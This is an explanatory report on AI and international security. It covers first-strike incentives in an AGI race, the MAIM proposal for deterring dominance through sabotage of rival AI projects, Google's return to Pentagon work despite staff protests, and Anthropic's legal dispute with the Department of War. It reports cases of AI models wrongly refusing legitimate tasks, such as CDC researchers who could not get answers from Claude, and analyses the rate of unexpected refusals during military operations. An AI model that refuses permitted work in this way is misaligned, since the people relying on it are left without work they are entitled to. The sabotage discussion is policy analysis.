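All four of these failures assume that powerful AI already exists. A war could also start earlier, as one state tries to stop another from getting it. The bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, helps explain why. War is destructive, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. They may fail because each misjudges the other's strength, which is easy to do when that strength depends on AI. They may also fail because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour the settlement later.

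Suppose two states are competing for influence worth 100 points a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, and each loses 100 points to the war whether it wins or not. Each can expect 400 points on average from fighting, so both would rather agree to split the influence evenly and get 500 each.

Now suppose that one of them will have AGI next year, which will cut the other's chance of winning a war to 10 per cent. Fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to the weaker state, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered, perhaps nothing. The stronger state can hand over all of this year's 100 points, but that is far less than the 400 the weaker state can expect from fighting now. It can also promise 500 over the decade, but would have no reason to keep its word once it had AGI. The weaker state therefore does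 better by attacking now, although both would have preferred the 500-point deal.

A gradual shift is much safer. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell by four percentage points a year, fighting next year would still be worth 0.46 × 900 − 100 = 314 to it. The stronger state could prevent war by giving up 86 of this year's 100 points and a smaller amount each year after that.

Pruet and colleagues similarly conclude that a country behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but has a much stronger reason to attack if they arrive abruptly and are decisive. Even a small lead could produce a sudden jump. In their example, a logistics plan may look sound until its tenth step, so an AI that plans ten steps ahead can set a trap for one that plans only nine. They add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond.

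If nuclear weapons make the loss from war 10,000 points instead of 100, attacking is worth −9,500, and the weaker state should wait even if it ends up with nothing. Attacking could be the better choice only if its leaders think losing the race would be about as bad as nuclear war, and Zweibelson thinks some might. On this view, a rival close to AGI may be vulnerable only in the short period before it can use what it has built, which could tempt a government into a nuclear first strike.

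Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. An AI race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The practitioner survey suggests that people around the US government no longer treat AGI as science fiction, so the first of these reasons may be weakening.

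The risk of a first strike therefore depends heavily on what leaders expect AI to do. Weisiger thinks AI's military advantages are likely to be limited, and that leaders who understood this would have little reason to attack first. Rong and Hu warn that if AGI favours the attacker, striking first becomes the best defence. Exaggerated claims about AI could thus lead leaders to start a war even if its real capabilities gave them no good reason to.

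AI might also help states keep their promises. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps let states make binding commitments. In the example, a reliable guarantee of 500 points would remove the reason to fight. But the weaker state would have to trust a system that the stronger one had probably built.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is much cheaper than war, so states are more likely to use it to stop a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that sabotage could be the basis of a new kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.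 Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states would deter one another, not calling for attacks.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals have a reason to intervene in either case, and the threat of intervention alone may be enough to stop the project.

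*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. Its precedents are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targeted countries could have destroyed the United States in return, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

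Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to punish an act that nobody could miss. But MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial. Rivals must be able to stop a research project before it succeeds, so they need to know roughly how far it has got.

### Could sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

Satellites can see a large data centre and its power supply, but not what its chips are doing, so a building that serves a chatbot may look like one where AI is designing its own successor. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances inside even a small data centre could be essentially impossible to see from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the difficulty of detection its central objection. Spies might detect more than satellites, but they would have to be inside the right company when the advance happened.

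Rivals would also need to agree on what would trigger sabotage. Lonergan doubts that states can define reliable signs that a project is nearing a critical point when they cannot yet describe the system it would produce. If they set the threshold too low, ordinary commercial research becomes a target, but if they set it too high, they may act too late. For example, a government that needs three months to confirm a warning and one more to prepare an attack would be too late if the project could go from the threshold to superintelligence in three months.

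MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises another doubt, about whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. A power cut delays a project, but copies of the model and the researchers' knowledge survive. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of spotting the project in time, an 80 per cent chance of deciding to act, and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Its overall chance of stopping the project is 28 per cent, and a rival that expected the project to give it a decisive advantage would probably take that risk.

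An attack could also escalate. In the earlier example, the weaker state stood to lose about 400 points if its rival got AGI. If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing this and nuclear war would mean losing 10,000 points, the attack is worthwhile only if it carries less than a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States probably would not.

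This conflicts with cybersecurity, because AI companies need strong defences to keep thieves and hostile states away from their models. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects become very hard to sabotage covertly, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they regard as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Better security on only one side could therefore be destabilising.

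The main developers are also private companies, whose interests may differ from those of their governments. A government might come under attack for a project it had not ordered and did not fully understand.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so they recommend measures to make the situation more stable.

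They are probably right about the motive, at least if governments come to believe that superintelligence is close. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat would reliably deter anyone. MAIM would work better if states agreed which projects were unacceptable, let inspectors see how they used their largest data centres, and built those centres far from cities. But inspections good enough to show that a rival had crossed an agreed threshold could also verify a treaty against crossing it. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a state that broke the treaty, and governments would guess much less about what their rivals were building.

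## Google staff and military work, 2018 to 2026

Armed forces depend on private companies for much of their most advanced AI, so the people who build it may have some influence over its military use. Google employees had a lot of influence in 2018, when about 4,000 of them objected to a small Pentagon contract and the company gave it up. In 2026 more than 600 objected to a much broader agreement, but Google signed it.

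### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone images and later produced the targeting software that US forces used against Iran. Google supplied AI for it under a contract worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The labelled footage helped the military choose targets, and the protesters argued against using AI in weapons.

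In April 2018 Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project, and several resigned. By early June Google had said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June, after months of internal debate that Kelleher (2018) describes in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, the company published principles for its work on AI.

Google's *AI Principles* listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology likely to cause overall harm. But Pichai said that Google would continue to help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). When judging a project, Google would also consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose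 tool or a custom one.

Later in 2018, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, according to Turner (2026) in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, went further and publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

The protest changed which company worked on Maven, but the US military still got its targeting software. Palantir took over the work, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made the resulting system an official programme with stable funding. Every US regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

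### Google's return to military work

Google moved back towards defence work in small steps. Together, The Next Web, EconoTimes (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026) and Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) report these steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Google and Amazon sign Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel worth about $1.2 billion |
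| December 2022 | Google wins a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
| February 2025 | Google removes the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles |
| May 2025 | Google Cloud announces approval to handle classified Pentagon data |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini model |
| March 2026 | Google supplies Gemini agents for unclassified Pentagon work |
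| April 2026 | Google agrees to classified use of Gemini |

In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME.

The most important step came on 4 February 2025, when Google removed from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason. It also called for companies and governments to work together on national security. The new principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights, but they do not rule out any particular use.

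Turner, a former DeepMind safety researcher, argues that deciding each case on its merits defeats the purpose of having principles, because it commits the company to nothing. Hassabis insisted that nothing had changed. A case-by-case test does have the advantage of letting Google accept purely defensive weapons that the old wording might have excluded. But the competition argument is at most a reason for Google to work with the US government, and it does not explain why Google also had to drop its promise on surveillance.

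### The 2026 agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while OpenAI and xAI signed. Google also signed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Google has not published the agreement, which amended an existing contract, but several of its terms have leaked. The Pentagon may use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under another clause, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for running autonomous weapons or picking their targets, unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must adjust its safety settings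 when the government asks.

Some news reports call the clause on weapons and surveillance a ban, but the quoted wording is weaker. "Should not" expresses a wish, and nobody has defined "appropriate" oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said the government can do anything lawful with the model. OpenAI seemed to have obtained a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though it had published only part of its contract. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026).

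A limit to "lawful" uses is also weak where few laws apply. Platformer points out that no US statute deals with autonomous weapons. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law.

### The employees' letter

On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. According to Quartz (2026), they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees to review new ones.

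Their main argument was that Google could not check how its AI was used on classified networks. Ordinary customers' requests to Gemini go through Google's computers, so the company can look for misuse. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own data centres, and that these send nothing back to Google. The employees wrote that harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and that the only way to be sure of avoiding them was to refuse all classified work.

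They were right that Google would be unable to see what the military did with Gemini. No public evidence shows that Gemini has selected targets, but the public probably would not hear of it if it had. It is less clear that refusing was the only answer. Turner signed the letter but thought it drew the line in the wrong place, because classified work includes projects he considered acceptable, such as missile defence.

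Turner had already written a 25-page alternative. It would have prohibited untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, and it provided for audits that would not expose military secrets. A seven-person review body would have advised on contracts and could have delayed each one by up to ten days. Managers could have overruled it, but all AI staff would have learned of this from a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never told Turner what they thought of it. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, so Google would probably still have had to choose between an agreement with weak limits and no agreement.

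### The case for the agreement

Google replied publicly that it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies. The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued in a memo to staff that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. Hassabis had earlier told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner replies that this seat produced no binding limits in the agreement. Outsiders cannot tell whether his presence prevented something worse.

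The US government made a broader case on 1 May, when the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with Google and seven other companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that AI will help troops combine data, understand a situation and decide faster than an enemy, and that having several suppliers prevents dependence on any one of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on a single partner would be irresponsible, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

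This last point is a strong one for a state that wants to deter attacks, because an opponent may fear an army less if a company could withdraw software the army depends on during a crisis. But it is an argument for having several suppliers, not for accepting any particular set of terms. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former Pentagon adviser, called the agreements necessary and overdue, mainly because so much Pentagon work is paperwork. She added that users would need training not to trust the models too much.

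### Who left, and why

Turner left Google on 9 June. By then he knew of one other person who had resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director in charge of Android security. Two more researchers followed in October. Andreas Kirsch resigned early in the month, and Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, had her last day on the 20th. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, but gave no total.

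Kirsch told the BBC that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google's oversight was inadequate, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Better testing and a stricter contract might have met both objections. Turner, by contrast, objected mainly to broken promises. He argued that colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons should explain how they could stay, admit that they no longer held to the pledge, or leave.

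No contract would have satisfied Liguori. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and became uneasy when she learned of Google's work for Israel's military. She stopped working the day after Google confirmed the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her as saying that such technology makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". She had also come to believe that the race to deploy general-purpose AI would do more harm than good even outside the military.

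Liguori said colleagues were afraid to speak up. Google says it prohibits retaliation and has channels for raising concerns. Some of those who stayed in London have tried to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, where the two sides disagreed about which staff the union should cover.

Most of DeepMind's departures in 2026 probably had little to do with defence. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of burnout, frustration at falling behind competitors, and the chance to own shares in rivals that were about to go public. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2018 pledge, left in August to start a company that Google is investing in. He has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

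### Why the second protest failed

Even with about 1,000 signatures, the 2026 letter had only a quarter as many as the 2018 Maven petition. It also came late, on the day Google signed, whereas the Maven petition concerned a contract that Google could allow to end.

Company policy partly explains this. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven (not the reporter of the same surname), says that Google learned from that dispute and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never announced the Pentagon agreement to staff, and some employees did not know about it. By then Google had also deleted the promise that protesters could have held it to and had been approved for classified work for eleven months, so it had decided to return to defence well before the letter.

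Competition between suppliers probably mattered at least as much. In 2026 the Pentagon could also use models from OpenAI and xAI, so a refusal by Google would have deprived it of little. If the Pentagon needed only one of four companies, and protests gave each an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all four refused, compared with 50 per cent for a single supplier. Protesters would do better if the companies refused together, and some staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, but Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied its model anyway. Google also had more to lose than in 2018, because the government had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. Turner thinks fear of the administration kept many people quiet, though nobody has shown that it determined Google's decision.

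Laura Nolan argues that layoffs, and managers' hopes of replacing engineers with AI, have weakened employees' bargaining power. That is plausible for most engineers but not for leading AI researchers, whom rivals were trying hard to recruit. In a single week in June, Google lost one of Gemini's leaders to OpenAI and a Nobel laureate to Anthropic. Turner had reasoned that a threat to quit from ten such people, or perhaps from Dean alone, would have more influence than the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers. As far as outsiders know, none of them made that threat over the agreement, so the idea was not tested.

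War is the weakest explanation for Google's move towards military work. Google changed its principles a year before the attack on Iran, and the Pentagon set its deadline seven weeks before the attack. The wars in Iran and Gaza seem to have motivated the protesters more than they persuaded the company.

The 2018 protest still had some influence eight years later. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and might back out again. This reluctance may be part of why Google's agreement came about two months after OpenAI's.

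Google has also turned down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been successful. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records seen by Bloomberg which show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google still seems to distinguish between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose tool, as it did in 2018. On a classified network, however, the military could use a general-purpose tool to help choose a drone's targets without Google's knowledge.

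## Anthropic and the US Department of War: setting conditions on military use

Google's protesters wanted the company to refuse all classified work, but Google accepted it with weak limits. Anthropic tried a middle course, supplying its Claude models to the US armed forces but refusing to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War responded by excluding the company from military contracts, and two federal courts then reached opposite results on whether the department could do this.

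### What each side wanted

Much of the evidence comes from emails and sworn statements reviewed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic gave them Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but already prohibited the two disputed uses. Despite these prohibitions, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

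The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended each limit differently in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The argument about weapons would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough, but better models would worsen the main surveillance concern, at least until Congress changed the law.

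Anthropic did not oppose military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, thought the law should be the only limit. His January order on "any lawful use" appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

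Two incidents added to the distrust. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. Later, in a conversation with another supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

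The phone call is the more serious problem, because a commander facing a missile that will land in ten minutes cannot wait for a company to answer. But the two sides could have solved this by agreeing on exceptions in advance while keeping the limits.

### The break

The main dates come from Lin's ruling, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, and Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

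| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's ban and one of the two designations |
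| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules 2–1 for the government |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the full court to refuse |

On 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a risk to national security or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its products without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would treat those products as essential to national security.

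Trump announced the ban more than an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Both allowed up to six months to phase Claude out of military systems. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, using targeting software that included Claude.

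The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter covered only customers' use of Claude in military contracts and so left most of Anthropic's customers unaffected. On 2 March, Michael wrote a memo describing Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

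### OpenAI's deal and the joint letter

Before the deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and they asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the two uses.

Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the contract included protections against domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it allowed use for all lawful purposes, and it prohibited OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy required human control. The department's policy regulates such weapons but does not ban them.

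OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It would run its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons, and would keep its own security-cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's employees that later leaked.

After public criticism, OpenAI announced revised terms on 2 March. These prohibited the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. They also excluded the department's intelligence agencies unless the two sides agreed to change the contract again. Altman admitted that the original deal had been rushed.

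The word "intentional" leaves some room for abuse. Still, the revision's ban on using bought data this way appears to go beyond existing law. If so, the Pentagon was willing to accept at least one limit beyond the law from a supplier within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own limits. OpenAI's terms on weapons remained much weaker than Anthropic's.

The letter did not bind anyone, and a company that ignored it could take over Anthropic's work. Some employees of both companies later supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, writing in a personal capacity.

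### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
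| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Made no difference to the outcome |

Lin held that the first law is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the department had broken its own rules. A senior intelligence official should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and he finished one working day after Hegseth announced the result. The department was supposed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but it never did.

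Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the military had installed a model, the company could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what users typed. The government then dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so.

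The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the second law more broadly. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude simply by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

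Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, notes that the majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. In one, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not get answers from Claude. They were using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

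Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that the second law also required malicious intent and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). At the hearing in May, she had asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic was a bad actor and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*).

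The majority's reading fits the phrase "any person", but it covers a very large number of suppliers, because every software company decides what its product will and will not do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would count as a risk for saying it would cut off customers who did not pay. Henderson's reading avoids this problem, but it could leave the department unable to use this law against a supplier that was dangerously careless but not malicious.

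The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by the wording of the laws. Lin pointed out that the department had accepted the same limits for two years and called Anthropic a risk only after the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons. The D.C. Circuit, however, found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion.

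The rulings differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. A failed contract negotiation can explain why the military would stop buying Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop, or why a defence contractor should give up Claude for work unrelated to the military. The courts do conflict over the formal designations, though. Lin found that the one before her was also retaliation, and it rested on largely the same evidence as the one before the Washington court.

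For now the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work, but Lin's order still blocks the wider ban and the boycott. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. The full court had not ruled on the petition when the government filed its reply on 18 November.

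### Do a supplier's limits make a force less reliable?

The court's majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses. That statement came from a think tank that supported the government in court.

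Anthropic's two contractual limits could not shut a model down, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's networks. If the department had breached them, Anthropic could only have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models. A model's training, however, can lead it to refuse a task at a critical moment. The department tests each version before using it, but testing may miss rare behaviour. A model that wrongly refuses one request in 100,000 would do so about ten times in a campaign with a million requests, yet a test of 10,000 requests would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

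However, any AI model may refuse or fail unexpectedly, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings are opaque. Replacing Claude therefore removes Anthropic's contract limits but leaves most of the unpredictability. Adding a second supplier would help more, as long as its model did not tend to refuse the same requests.

Anthropic's argument concerns a different kind of failure, in which the model carries out its instructions badly. At the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, 1,000 targets a day, an autonomous system that misidentified 1 per cent of them would strike ten wrong targets a day. If a model refused to process 1 per cent, a person would have to process ten targets a day. In an offensive campaign, the refusals would usually do much less harm than the mistakes. In missile defence, the refusals could do much more harm, because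 there may be no time for a person to take over.

At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both remarks supported the government's case for distrusting a supplier, but they are at least as good a reason not to let the model choose whom to kill. The department could answer that it only wanted permission, and that its own officers would decide when a system was ready. That is a fair reply if the officers test the system well, but a supplier may know more than they do about how its model fails, and officers in the middle of a war will be under pressure to use whatever they have.

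Neither limit seems likely to weaken deterrence much at present. A foreign government deciding whether to attack will not care whether the Pentagon can use Claude to watch Americans. The limit on weapons could matter more, since defending against a large drone attack may require machines to fire without waiting for people. But cheap, specialised software has guided drones to their targets in Ukraine, so the United States does not need Claude for this. Excluding Claude altogether may harm the military more, because it also loses the model for planning and intelligence analysis. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities".

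A military can plan around a clear limit it knows about in advance by using another system for the prohibited task. It is much harder to plan around a limit that is vague, hidden in a model's training or dependent on a phone call. On this evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to demand clear terms and advance notice of what Claude would refuse. It had a weaker case for demanding no limits beyond the law.

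### How much bargaining power did Anthropic have?

Anthropic's product was hard to replace quickly. The military used it in a war the day after the president banned it, and Michael kept negotiating even after the designation. But this helped Anthropic only temporarily. Once OpenAI and others were available on classified networks, the department could wait for them to replace it.

The government could also do far more than cancel a contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Any other supplier considering refusing the Pentagon's terms would have seen these risks.

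Lin's ruling removes much of that threat, because it stops the government from punishing a supplier across the whole economy. But under the D.C. Circuit's decision, a company that refuses the department's terms may still lose its own contract and its sales to every contractor that would use its product for military work. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue if the measures took full effect.

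Anthropic regained some influence in April, when it announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and offered it for defensive work. White House officials discussed working with the company. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, had begun using the model. The government badly wanted Mythos, but the department still did not accept the two limits.

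Anthropic's refusal kept its own model, but not other companies' models, out of uses it considered unsafe, at least under the terms of its contracts. The dispute may have helped OpenAI get stronger terms on surveillance by drawing public attention to what the first version left out, but OpenAI has not published enough of the negotiations to confirm this.

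## Should AI researchers work on defence?

Anthropic set its limits as a company, but individual researchers also have to decide which work to accept. In 2026 two researchers urged their colleagues to refuse military money, while two others urged them to lead work on arms control, which involves close contact with defence experts. An older view is that AI researchers should help armed forces directly. The answer depends largely on the kind of work, since a good reason for refusing to build targeting software may not justify refusing to test it.

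### The case for refusing

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, borrow an idea from the scholar Michael Rothberg. An "implicated subject" contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it, but does not control it or do the harm directly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research grew up with military funding, and some of its results now go into weapons that kill people.
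2. AI researchers help to produce those results and benefit through grants, salaries and status.
3. People who help to sustain a harmful system can also help to change it, especially if they act together.
4. AI researchers should therefore avoid military funding and collaboration where they can, and organise against military uses of their work.

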